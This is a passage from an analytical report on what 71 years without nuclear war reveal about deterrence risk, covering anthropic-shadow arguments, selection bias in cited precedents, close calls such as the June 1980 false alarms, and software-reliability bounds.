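Ćirković and colleagues' numbers can illustrate the cancellation. Suppose *Q* is still 10% and Jack, in the eleventh generation, finds one past eruption. He compares a true rate of one in two with a true rate of one in eleven, the rate he observed. Given survival, a single eruption is about 4 times as probable at the higher rate, which is claim (B). But the chance of surviving eleven generations is only about 0.14% at the higher rate, compared with 39% at the lower one. That favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1, which is claim (A). Dividing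 280 by 4 leaves about 70 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. Jack would get the same answer if he counted eruptions and ignored survival.

Thomas thinks the shadow's defenders see (B) but overlook (A), as a doctor might read a test result and forget how common the disease is. Thomas finds the same oversight in a 2019 estimate of the natural extinction rate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. They worried that intelligent observers may take a long time to develop, so that humans would find a long safe past however high the risk was. They corrected for this by taking the arrival of observers as given, but that arrival is itself evidence that the risk was low. People make the same mistake if they dismiss the nuclear record because anyone asking in 2026 must have 71 quiet years behind them.

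Thomas also imagines Jill, who studies the Earth from Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Unlike Jack, she could have discovered a fatal eruption on Earth. They know the same history, and the only extra fact Jack has is that he is Jack. That fact is equally probable at every eruption rate, so if Jill may treat the Earth's survival as evidence, Jack may too.

The most disputable step is Thomas's treatment of people who do not yet know who they are or when they live. In the volcano model, the number of people who ever live depends on the eruptions, and some philosophers think this should affect what Jack and Jill believe. Thomas expects controversy here, but replies that we should match our beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, and that reasoning about a coin toss should not depend on how many people will eventually exist because of it.

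### Reasoning from who we might have been

Some philosophers start from ignorance about who they are, and they often use one of two rules. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if someone had drawn a world at random according to its probability and then drawn you at random from its inhabitants. Under the *self-indication assumption*, you also start by giving more weight to worlds with more people.

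Jessica Taylor's *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* shows that the self-sampling assumption supports the shadow no more than the self-indication assumption does, though it might seem to because every world it considers contains an observer. In her model, a cold war causes extinction with a probability of 99% in a high-risk world and 10% in a low-risk one. Equal numbers of people live before and after it, unless extinction removes the later group. Someone alive after the cold war can rule out every world that ended. The chance of survival was 1% under high risk and 90% under low risk, so the odds favour low risk by 90 to 1 under either assumption.

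The rules give the same answer because every surviving world in Taylor's model has the same total population. That isn't true in the running example, because a world with a 2% yearly risk has a shorter expected future than one with a 0.1% risk. Suppose there are very many worlds, all with the same yearly risk and a steady population, and that a nuclear war kills everyone. Deterrence then lasts 50 years on average under luck and 1,000 under design. People in the first year make up 1 in 50 of everyone who lives from 1955 onwards under luck, and 1 in 1,000 under design. A person in 1955 who used self-sampling would therefore have favoured luck by 20 to 1 before there was any record. By 2026 those odds would have fallen to about 5 to 1.

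This pessimism is a form of the *doomsday argument*, which holds that history is probably short because we would be unlikely to find ourselves so early in a very long one. Accepting or rejecting that argument changes only the starting odds. The 71 quiet years still shift those odds towards design by a factor of 3.9.

### The best defence of the shadow

A better defence of the shadow assumes that many worlds really exist. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, a student paper in philosophy, borrows a reply to the argument that God must have adjusted the laws of physics to allow life. If there are many universes, some will allow life by chance, and living things will find themselves in one of those. Likewise, if there are many versions of the Earth, some will avoid nuclear war by luck, and most people will live on those because the others have lost most of their population.

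The paper assumes that a global nuclear war kills 95% of people and that 95% of worlds had such a war before 2020. For every 100 worlds, the five peaceful ones then hold five full Earths' worth of people, and the other 95 hold 4.75. About 51% of people would live in a peaceful world, so being in one would not be surprising. But if only 5% of worlds had a war, more than 99% of people would live in a peaceful one. Finding yourself in a peaceful world therefore still favours the 5% hypothesis over the 95% one by nearly 2 to 1, although the existence of many worlds weakens the evidence.

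To remove it altogether, a defender must also assume that war kills everyone and that we should compare ourselves only with people living at the same date. Every such person has a peaceful past whether the verdict is design or luck, so they can learn nothing from it. If we compare ourselves instead with everyone who has lived since 1955, people looking back on 71 quiet years are a larger share of the total under design, and the odds are about 2.2 to 1 in its favour. If we also include future people, the odds become the doomsday argument's 5 to 1 in favour of luck.

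The defence therefore depends on a choice of comparison group that nuclear history cannot settle. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) describes how an analysis might use a series of nested groups, extending to all mammals or all animals. It also points out that in these problems other people actually see the data we might have seen, whereas in ordinary statistics such data are usually hypothetical. This difference is a reason to take the many-worlds defence seriously, but it does not justify choosing the one comparison group that eliminates the evidence.

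Another reason to reject the strict shadow is that it leads to worse bets. Imagine 1,000 worlds, half with a 0.1% yearly risk of nuclear war and half with a 2% risk. After 71 years, about 466 of the safer worlds and 119 of the riskier ones have had no war. If people in each peaceful world bet that theirs is one of the safer ones, they win in about 80% of those worlds, even if war left no survivors where it happened. Anyone who refused to learn from survival would treat it as an even bet.

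Some people in the riskier worlds will be misled. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* notes that Bayesian inference has never guaranteed good answers from every possible set of data. Misleading data are generally improbable, but they are less so here, because a world with a 2% annual risk has a 24% chance of producing a record like ours. The odds of 3.9 to 1 already take that chance into account, which is why they are no higher.

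### The running example with survivors

Most nuclear wars would leave many people alive to look back on them. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* explains that, as a result, the odds that a randomly chosen person comes from a peaceful history are higher than the odds of peace itself, but only by a factor equal to the population without a war divided by the population with one. The closer that factor is to one, the more our survival tells us about how likely peace was.

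Suppose that 80% of people would survive. With a world population of about 8 billion, that means 1.6 billion deaths, in line with Hellman's expectation that a full-scale war would kill over a billion. Suppose also, as a concession to the shadow, that we take our being alive as given. The chance that a living person has a peaceful past is then:

- under design, 0.931 / (0.931 + 0.8 × 0.069), or about 0.944
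- under luck, 0.238 / (0.238 + 0.8 × 0.762), or about 0.281

The likelihood ratio is 0.944 divided by 0.281, or about 3.4. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table, which start from even odds and use the illustrative risks of 0.1% and 2% a year.

| Share of people who survive a nuclear war | Odds of design to luck | Probability of design |
|---|---|---|
| Survival counts as ordinary evidence (Thomas) | 3.9 to 1 | 80% |
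| 80% | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 50% | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 5% (*Nuclear Fine-Tuning*) | 1.2 to 1 | 54% |
| None (strict shadow) | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The figure of 0.281 means that under the luck verdict, about 72% of people alive today would be living after a nuclear war. Taylor credits Michael Vassar with the similar point that if nuclear risk had been very high, we should expect to find traces of past nuclear wars, because survivors would have rebuilt.

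A defender of the survivorship objection could count only people with the leisure and education to ask the question. If their share among survivors were a tenth of what it was before the war, an 80% survival rate would have the same effect as 8%, and the odds would fall to about 1.2 to 1. This is the comparison-group problem again, which Thomas's argument avoids. This report therefore uses odds of 3.9 to 1. A reader who rejects Thomas's argument but expects most people to survive a nuclear war can use 3.4 to 1, which is only slightly lower.

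Part of the shadow's appeal may come from a different and sounder idea, that surviving a gamble does not make it safe. Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, uses the example of a revolver to separate the two. If you know that half the chambers hold bullets, you learn nothing about the next pull of the trigger by surviving one. If you thought the gun might be empty, surviving is evidence that it is. How much you learn depends on how sure you were beforehand, and it would be the same if you had fired into the ground. Dynomight starts with an average yearly risk of nuclear war of 1% and updates it on 62 years of peace. Someone who was unsure of the figure should lower it to about 0.64%, but someone who was nearly certain of it should lower it only to 0.986%.

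### Hellman's exclusion of 10%

In a footnote, Hellman leaves open whether his exclusion of a 10% yearly risk would stand if McNamara was right about luck.

Suppose someone began by thinking that a 10% annual chance of nuclear war was as likely as a 1% chance. After 71 years without a nuclear war, they should favour 1% by about 870 to 1. Allowing for survivorship hardly changes this. If 80% of people would survive a war and we take our being alive as given, the odds against 10% are still more than 700 to 1. The 10% figure would become plausible again only if a war would kill nearly everyone and we also used the narrow comparison group.

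Hellman's footnote treats the claim that we were lucky and the claim that the risk was enormous every year as one claim. McNamara could be right that we were lucky even if the risk was not enormous every year. Most people would call it lucky to have survived 71 years at 2% a year. A few years could also have been much more dangerous than the rest, even if we rule out a constant 10% risk. The chance of surviving five years at 10% each is 59%, and Kennedy's estimate for 1962 alone was higher than 10%. The survival record is therefore compatible with a lot of luck, but it is very hard to reconcile with a 10% risk sustained over 71 years.

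### Precedents that planners choose because they lasted

A planner who looks for lasting regimes and then cites how long they lasted is in the same position as David with the centenarians. Thomas's argument does not help here. Survival is evidence against a high risk when a high risk would have made it improbable, but a planner who searches until they find a lasting regime will probably find one whether such regimes usually last or usually fail.

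Suppose states set up 100 regimes, each with a 2% yearly risk of failure. After 71 years, about 24 survive. A planner who studies only those sees some 1,700 years of combined operation without a failure, and may conclude that regimes of this kind hardly ever fail. The full list contains 76 failures in about 3,800 years of operation, which gives the correct rate of 2% a year. The planner could have counted those failures, because they left plenty of living witnesses and archives.

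Seventy-one years without a nuclear war therefore give us some evidence about the yearly risk of one, because that is the risk we set out to measure. They are much weaker evidence about deterrence regimes in general if we picked nuclear deterrence as the example because it had not failed.

Some of the AI literature risks this mistake. Hatz finds scholars modelling AI institutions on the International Civil Aviation Organization, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the physics laboratory CERN, all of which still operate. Studying working institutions is a sensible way to learn how to build one, but it cannot show how often such institutions fail. Other scholars in Hatz's review avoid the problem by pointing to the IAEA's trouble with enforcement or by studying treaties that have since collapsed.

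A fairer list starts from what people could have known when each regime began:

1. Define the class by its purpose and membership, for example "agreements or threats by which rival great powers tried to contain a military danger".
2. Fix the dates, and take the names from treaty registers and records of the time, since later histories tend to remember the famous cases.
3. Write down what will count as failure before looking up any results.
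4. Count every regime on the list, including those still running, and divide the failures by the total years of operation.

The third step needs care because a treaty's end is not always a failure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives contrasting examples. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade ended when the agreement that created the World Trade Organization absorbed its rules. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty was meant to last indefinitely, but the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the terms. Treaty texts offer little guidance on how to judge an ending. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines the termination terms of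 a range of arms control and environmental treaties and finds no criteria for declaring a whole treaty finished. The terms mostly cover what happens when one state wants to leave.

A list made this way would include some arrangements that looked sound for a long time. From 1871 to 1914 no two of Europe's great powers went to war with each other. Alliances and mass armies threatened any attacker with a general war, and in 1898 the Warsaw banker Jan Bloch argued that modern firepower had made such a war close to suicidal. An observer at the end of 1913 who applied the running example's risks to those 42 years would have more than doubled the odds in favour of design. The reasoning would have been correct, but the system failed the following summer. A planner may leave out pre-1914 deterrence because it lacked nuclear weapons, but the same rule would also exclude non-nuclear successes.

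The naval limits between the world wars failed more visibly. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, which scrapped or cancelled many ships. Competition moved to cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, the limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor five years later. Because the limits were still in force in 1930, a study ending that year would have counted them as a success.

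The Biological Weapons Convention is harder to classify, because it is still in force. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official custodians, secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992, under Boris Yeltsin. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* treats the convention as a case study in verification problems that AI agreements would share.

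Even a complete list of regimes can understate failure, as the Biological Weapons Convention shows. A researcher working in 1978 would have marked it as intact, however carefully they had selected their cases. Where members can cheat in secret, the number of known failures is a minimum, so a planner should also record how anyone would have found out about a violation. The planner also has to count violations differently from wars, because a major party broke the convention for years and no biological war followed.

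These three cases cannot supply a failure rate, because they were chosen for having failed. Adding famous failures to a list of famous successes still selects cases by outcome. Until someone compiles a full list of such regimes, a planner who cites one that lasted can show that they can last, but not how often they do.

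## What close calls say about a safety system

A *close call* is an event that moved towards nuclear use but stopped short of it. People cite the same close calls whether they credit good design or luck for nuclear survival. Weiner's *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence* describes the usual account, in which deterrence fails "safe" because cooler heads prevail, the technical safeguards work, and leaders choose not to launch. Weiner finds it more plausible that many of these escapes were coincidences.

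Any close call can be cited as evidence that a safety system is fragile, because at least one safeguard failed, or that it is robust, because something else then stopped the event. By Bayes' rule, how far the whole pattern of close calls favours one account depends on how much more probable that pattern would be if the system were robust than if it were fragile, or the reverse.

### Concorde before the crash

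Hellman takes the example of Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Until July 2000 the aircraft had no fatalities and looked far safer than the subsonic fleet. Then a single crash made it, statistically, the most dangerous airliner in the world, because it had made so few flights. The crash had four steps:

1. A tyre hit debris on the runway and burst.
2. The burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank.
3. The leaking fuel caught fire.
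4. The fire brought the aircraft down.

Concorde's tyres had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate on subsonic aircraft, and more than 10% of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. The first half of the chain leading to a fatal crash had therefore happened repeatedly. An analyst could have used data on fuel leaks from other aircraft to estimate the chance that a leak would start a fire, adjusting for differences in airflow and ignition sources. Hellman thinks this analysis might well have led to the fleet being grounded before anyone died.

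The Concorde record was easy to interpret because it included harmless tyre failures, and because the subsonic fleet showed the normal rate of such failures. Nobody has a complete list of nuclear false alarms, and there is no other nuclear-armed world to compare with ours.

### How many barriers were left

Suppose a system has four barriers between a false alarm and a launch. In a robust version each barrier fails one time in ten, and in a fragile version each fails one time in two.

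| What happened to the alarm | Probability if robust | Probability if fragile | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the first barrier | 90% | 50% | Robust, by 1.8 to 1 |
| Passed two barriers, stopped at the third | 0.9% | 12.5% | Fragile, by about 14 to 1 |

An alarm that reached the third barrier is much stronger evidence than one that stopped at the first, but the weaker evidence adds up. Ten alarms that stopped at the first barrier, together with one that reached the third, favour the robust version of the system by about 26 to 1. A historian who wrote about only the one that reached the third would conclude that the system was fragile.

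These figures assume that the barriers fail independently, so that all four robust barriers fail together once in 10,000 alarms. But suppose that one alarm in 100 arrives when everybody already expects an attack, and that all four barriers then fail. They would then fail together about once in 100 alarms, and a long record of alarms in calmer times would be little help in detecting this risk.

For any real close call, we should ask which barriers failed, which held and which the event never reached. We should also ask whether the cause of the early failures would have made the later barriers fail too.

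### The false alarms of June 1980

Two American false alarms in June 1980 suit this test because the government has declassified many of the documents about them. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the alarms almost minute by minute from these documents and a Senate report.

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) received data from all the warning satellites and radars, and sent its analysis to the other command centres. At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD then reported that no sensor had detected an attack, and the crews shut their engines down.

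Missiles kept appearing on the displays. Strategic Air Command saw 2,020 land-based ones, and the Pentagon saw 200 from submarines. A later display showed 220 that had supposedly landed already. The Pentagon's duty officer called a conference of the command centres at 2:39 and raised it to a more senior level ten minutes later, even though everyone involved reportedly believed by then that the data were false. That step launched an airborne command post over the Pacific. The alert lasted 33 minutes.

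A faulty 47-cent computer chip caused the false alarm. NORAD constantly sent the other centres a message to check that the circuits worked. The message gave the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, and the chip inserted 2s into it at random.

| Barrier | What happened on 3 June |
|---|---|
| Displays show correct data | Failed |
| Strategic Air Command waits for confirmation before acting | Failed, though starting engines was reversible |
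| NORAD checks the satellites and radars | Held within about three minutes |
| Conference of officers dismisses the alarm | Held, but only after moving up a level |
| Conference with the president | Never reached |
| Order to launch | Never reached |

The sensor check was largely independent of the fault, because the chip corrupted the data NORAD sent out, not the data it received. Strategic Air Command also had its own feed from the sensors that detect submarine-launched missiles, although it depended on NORAD's analysis for land-based missiles. The human barriers were less independent. Podvig argues that procedures built on the assumption that the Soviet Union could attack at any minute shape the "sound judgement" of the people who follow them. In a real crisis, that assumption could have weakened several barriers at once.

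Three days later, the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) confirms that this time the conference lasted about two minutes and stayed at the lower level. The officers in the conference had apparently learned from 3 June, but Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines and kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the conference had ended.

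Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter to expect more false alerts but said "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Podvig draws nearly the opposite lesson, that a human in the loop guarantees nothing, because officers with direct evidence that there was no attack still gave weight to random numbers on a screen.

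The June 1980 incident is weak evidence about whether the system was robust or fragile. Cheap chips fail as often in a robust system as in a fragile one. The needless escalation was more likely in a fragile system, while the quick sensor check was more likely in a robust one, and the incident did not test the final barriers. We would have learned much more from the same fault during a severe crisis.

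### How close the known cases came

The best-known collection of close calls is *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report from the British institute Chatham House. It lists thirteen cases between 1962 and 2002, four of them from the autumn of 1962. The others include the June 1980 false alarm, a Soviet satellite false alarm in September 1983, a Norwegian research rocket that Russian radar detected in 1995, and two confrontations between India and Pakistan. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky, and that individuals "saved the day" on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol. They ask how long such judgements can keep favouring caution.

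Their list includes only cases in which misjudgement or misperception nearly led to nuclear use, so it can show that such incidents happened, but not what share of all alarms became that serious. That share may be small. The Senate report on the June 1980 alarms found that American command centres held 1,500 to 2,000 routine missile conferences a year, and that fewer than 100 a year concerned a possible threat to North America.

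Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examines dozens of alleged nuclear crises and twelve technical incidents since 1945, and rejects the idea that luck saved the world. Tertrais finds that the people in charge of nuclear weapons were, with rare exceptions, responsible, prudent and careful, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, similarly suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since 1962.

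Chatham House's own list offers some support for Tertrais. If the decisive person in each of the thirteen cases had been as likely to escalate as to hold back, the chance of thirteen cautious outcomes would have been one in 8,192. So either people in those positions tend strongly towards caution, or other safeguards helped prevent escalation. But even a strong tendency towards caution may not be enough for safety. If each case had a 5% chance of ending in war, the chance of avoiding war in all thirteen would still be about 51%.

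Podvig (2025) argues in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that there were further barriers to a launch behind the individual officer. In 1983 the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a satellite warning of several American missiles was false. Weiner quotes him as saying later, "They were lucky it was me on shift that night." Podvig thinks Soviet commanders would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway. If they had believed it, they could at most have triggered a preliminary command at that point, which opened the channels for a launch order without giving one. Under Soviet procedure, they would then have waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. So even if it was lucky that Petrov was on duty, his presence may have made little difference to the probability of war.

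Podvig also describes a rare case in which the number of people tested is known. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent a combat alert order to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. All but one recognised it as a mistake. The operators were sceptical because they knew their equipment was unreliable. Better equipment should produce fewer false alarms, but operators may be more likely to believe the ones that remain.

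Agreeing that Chatham House's thirteen close calls took place does not settle whether the luck verdict or the design verdict is right. That depends on how likely the cases were to end in war. The luck verdict fits a yearly risk of 2%, which adds up to 142 percentage points over 71 years. If all of that risk had come through the thirteen cases, the average case would have needed about an 11% chance of causing a war. The design verdict fits a yearly risk of 0.1%, which adds up to 7.1 points, or about 0.5% per case.

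### Fewer accidents, or fewer known ones

Even a dangerous past might be a poor guide to the present. In *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, Wildeford (2022) counts ten accidental incidents that had a non-negligible chance of leading to a nuclear exchange, none of them after 1995. Wildeford attributes the decline to better warning technology, the end of the Cold War and the reduction of arsenals from over 63,000 weapons to under 14,000, but acknowledges that the calmer period may be ending.

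Ten incidents are known from the fifty years to 1995, and none from the next 27. At the earlier rate of one every five years, the probability of a gap that long is below 0.5%, so the fall is very unlikely to be chance. Either incidents became rarer or people stopped hearing about them.

Wildeford puts the chance of another incident between 2022 and 2032 at 28%, and the chance that any one incident leads to a nuclear exchange at 5%. Multiplying these gives a risk of about 1.4% for the decade, which Wildeford reports as roughly 2%. The 5% depends heavily on an initial guess that one incident in ten would escalate, which Wildeford then lowered because ten incidents had not escalated.

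Secrecy could explain part of the fall. American documents generally become public after 25 years, so in 2022 the archives were only beginning to open for the period when the incidents seem to stop. People who replied to Wildeford also noted that six of the ten incidents were mainly American and that none came from China, France, Israel, India, North Korea, Pakistan or Britain. Those countries have far fewer weapons, but they also disclose less. Another respondent argued that China's move towards launching on warning, before any incoming missile lands, would raise the risk of an accident. Russia's published doctrine has also mentioned that option since 2020, although Podvig suspects that its basic procedures have not changed.

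People also have personal reasons to keep quiet. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* cites the wish to avoid blame and protect their unit's reputation. Podvig finds almost no documentary evidence of Soviet incidents and relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, but is fairly confident that the most serious ones are now known.

Undercounting close calls can make the past look safer or more dangerous than it was. In the four-barrier example, the system would look too robust if deep incidents were missing from the record and too fragile if shallow ones were. Some of both kinds are probably missing. Before June 1980, NORAD did not record the false messages that its computers produced two or three times a year, most of which were presumably shallow.

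*What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, a forum post, uses figures from industry to make up for missing data. Industrial studies find 50 to 100 near misses for every accident. If each of thirteen nuclear close calls had a 1% chance of ending in war, the total chance of war was about 12%. If there were ten times as many close calls, as the post suggests, it was about 73%. But the second figure assumes that the hidden incidents were as dangerous as the famous ones. The industrial ratio is also uncertain because each industry defines a near miss differently, and other estimates are as high as 3,000 near misses per accident.

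### How people learn from a near miss

The way people who run a safety system interpret its close calls can change the system. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organisations learn from obvious failures but tend to count near misses as successes. In one of the paper's experiments, every participant saw the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph describing near misses. People who learned of near misses that had ended well felt safer and accepted more risk. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish this felt risk from calculated risk, because someone can know the odds and still feel that the odds have improved.

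The same pattern appears with natural disasters. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011), both risk professionals and the public took fewer precautions after near misses involving floods or hurricanes. In one such near miss, a house escaped damage because of where a tree happened to stand.

The effect depends on how people interpret the event. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the next danger and make riskier decisions. But Dillon, in *Close encounters*, cites a study of the 1996 hurricane season, when Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina and Hurricane Fran followed. The researchers found no sign that Bertha had made residents ignore warnings about Fran.

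It can be reasonable to feel safer after a close call, because the escape may be evidence that a barrier is strong. But it is a mistake to credit the barrier with an escape that had some other cause.

Nuclear officials may be especially prone to mistaking a lucky escape for a controlled one. Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, traces overconfidence in the control of nuclear crises to failures to learn from them, and studies France, where some of the causes are particularly acute. Pelopidas disputes the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into prudence. If they don't, a leader can get through a crisis without feeling the danger and remember it as proof that such crises are manageable. Pelopidas also warns that scholars have relied on theory instead of primary sources, and that the last senior witness of the Cuban crisis has died. Each of these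 makes the mistake easier, and a barrier that depends on leaders remembering their fear may weaken with every crisis that ends well.

### The running example with close calls

In the running example, the illustrative yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.1% under design and 2% under luck, so 71 years without a war favour design by 3.9 to 1. Because those odds already reflect the absence of war, the close calls add evidence only through how probable their pattern is under each verdict, given that no nuclear war occurred.

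Suppose that the record contains exactly one crisis with an even chance of ending in nuclear war, which was Kennedy's upper figure for 1962, and that all the risk comes through crises of that kind. Under luck they must then occur about once every 25 years, since half of them end in war. Over 71 years we should expect an average of 1.42 such crises that end peacefully under luck, and 0.071 under design. If the average number is *m* and crises strike at random, the chance of exactly one is *m* × e^(−*m*). That gives:

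- under luck, 1.42 × e^(−1.42), or about 34%
- under design, 0.071 × e^(−0.071), or about 6.6%

The pattern is about five times as likely under luck as under design. Dividing the previous odds of 3.9 to 1 for design by 5 gives about 0.8 to 1, a probability of 44%.

A reader who accepts Tertrais's account will use a very different ratio, close to 1. If many independent barriers still stood between each close call and nuclear war, the known incidents are mostly faulty chips and misread signals. These occur about as often under either verdict, so they barely change the odds.

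| How the pattern of close calls bears on the verdicts | Odds of design to luck | Probability of design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times likelier under luck | 0.8 to 1 | 44% |
| Twice as likely under luck | 2 to 1 | 66% |
| 1.1 times likelier under luck | 3.5 to 1 | 78% |
| Twice as likely under design | 7.8 to 1 | 89% |

The bottom row suits a reader who thinks a fragile system would have produced far more deep incidents than historians have found. The top row raises the risk to plan for in the coming year from about 0.5% to about 1.2%. It also cancels the reassurance from those 71 years of survival, because a reader who began at even odds and accepts that one crisis in that period was a coin toss ends up slightly favouring luck as the explanation.

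## Whether one survived history can validate a design

The running example compares how well two chosen risks fit the record. Engineers who certify a safety system ask the harder question of whether the record shows that the risk is below an acceptable limit. For nuclear deterrence, the answer depends heavily on the limit.

### What 71 clean years rule out

A 95% upper bound on the yearly risk is the highest risk that would still have had a 5% chance of producing the record. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of 71 years without a nuclear war is (1 − *p*)^71. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

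*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/71), or about 4.1%

Any higher risk would have produced such a clean record less than one time in twenty. The test doesn't rule out any lower risk, including Hellman's 1% and both figures in the running example.

The same equation gives the length of record needed to show that the risk is below 0.1%:

0.999^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000 years

Counting from 1955, that demonstration would take until about 4950. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of years of peace, so another 71 would only halve it.

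The 4.1% bound is an upper limit on the annual risk, not an estimate of it. Even if the true risk were one in a million, 71 years of survival would give the same bound. The record therefore cannot show that deterrence is safe, but that does not mean deterrence is dangerous.

### What reliability engineers found

Software engineers reached the same limit when computers began to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. The first failure would take more than 1.1 million years on average with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. We have only one nuclear history, so we cannot shorten the wait by running copies in parallel.

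One way round this is to test the parts separately and calculate the reliability of the whole. An earlier version of Butler and Finelli's paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), gives the example of a system that runs three programs and uses the majority answer, so that the other two can outvote one that goes wrong. Each program fails once in a million runs. If the programs fail independently and run once a second, the system has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. If their failures are not independent, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Proving that the programs rarely fail together takes as much testing as proving the whole system reliable. The safeguards against a mistaken nuclear launch present the same problem.

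Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record says about the future if we know nothing else. Suppose failures occur at an unknown constant rate *r*, and we start by treating every rate as equally plausible. After *T* clean years, each rate gets a weight of e^(−*rT*), the chance that it would have produced the record. Averaging the chance of *t* more clean years over all the rates, with those weights, gives

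*T* / (*T* + *t*)

When *t* equals *T*, this is one half, so a failure-free period has an even chance of being followed by another of the same length. For nuclear deterrence, that means a 50% chance of getting from 2026 to 2097 without a war. The chance of ten more years is 71/81, or 88%, and the chance of a thousand is about 7%.

These figures depend on how we represent ignorance. Treating every rate as equally plausible gives ten times as much initial weight to annual risks between 1% and 10% as to those between 0.1% and 1%. If we instead started by treating annual risks of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% as equally likely, the same record would imply an 87% chance of surviving another 71 years. Littlewood and Strigini accept that the choice is debatable, but reply that changing it cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude. That is right for their aviation examples, but the nuclear gap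 is smaller, 71 years against 3,000, so the starting assumption matters a good deal.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject after two decades. They found their basic message still valid but objected to readers treating it as a fixed numerical limit for all software. How much dependability anyone can show depends on the system and the other evidence available.

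### What other evidence buys

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that anyone who wants great confidence after a short test must already have most of it before the test. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) helped to found a cautious method for using such prior confidence, now called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as "I am 50% confident that the yearly risk is 0.1% or less". They then calculate the lowest confidence that any set of starting beliefs consistent with that statement would give after taking the record into account.

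With a clean record, the worst case is that the risk is exactly 0.1% if it is low, and just at the limit the assessor hopes to exclude if it is not. For a limit of 2%, these are the two figures in the running example. Someone who began at 50% should therefore be at least 80% confident that the risk is below 2%, the same figure the example gives for design. The table gives the corresponding minimum for other limits and starting points.

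| Claim about the yearly risk | Began 20% confident of 0.1% or less | Began 50% confident | Began 80% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4% | 81% | 94% | 99% |
| Below 2% | 49% | 80% | 94% |
| Below 1% | 32% | 66% | 88% |
| 0.1% or less | 20% | 50% | 80% |

In the bottom row, 71 years of peace guarantee no increase in confidence, because that record would be about as likely if the risk were slightly above 0.1%. A planner who wants to claim a risk that low needs grounds other than the record.

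Prior evidence also improves forecasts. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) applies worst-case reasoning to the chance that a system will keep running without failure. By this reasoning, someone who began 50% confident that the annual risk of nuclear war was 0.1% or less should now put the chance of another 71 years without one at 77% or more. Someone who began with Littlewood and Strigini's form of ignorance should put it at 50%.

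For an aircraft, prior evidence can come from design reviews, similar models and component tests, such as the data on Concorde's tyres. Such evidence is harder to find for deterrence. Using the forecasts that Williams and colleagues collected would count the record of survival twice. Inspections of warning and command systems would be better, but most of the results would be secret. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) points out that even expert assessments made before operation can be badly wrong, as they were for the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant.

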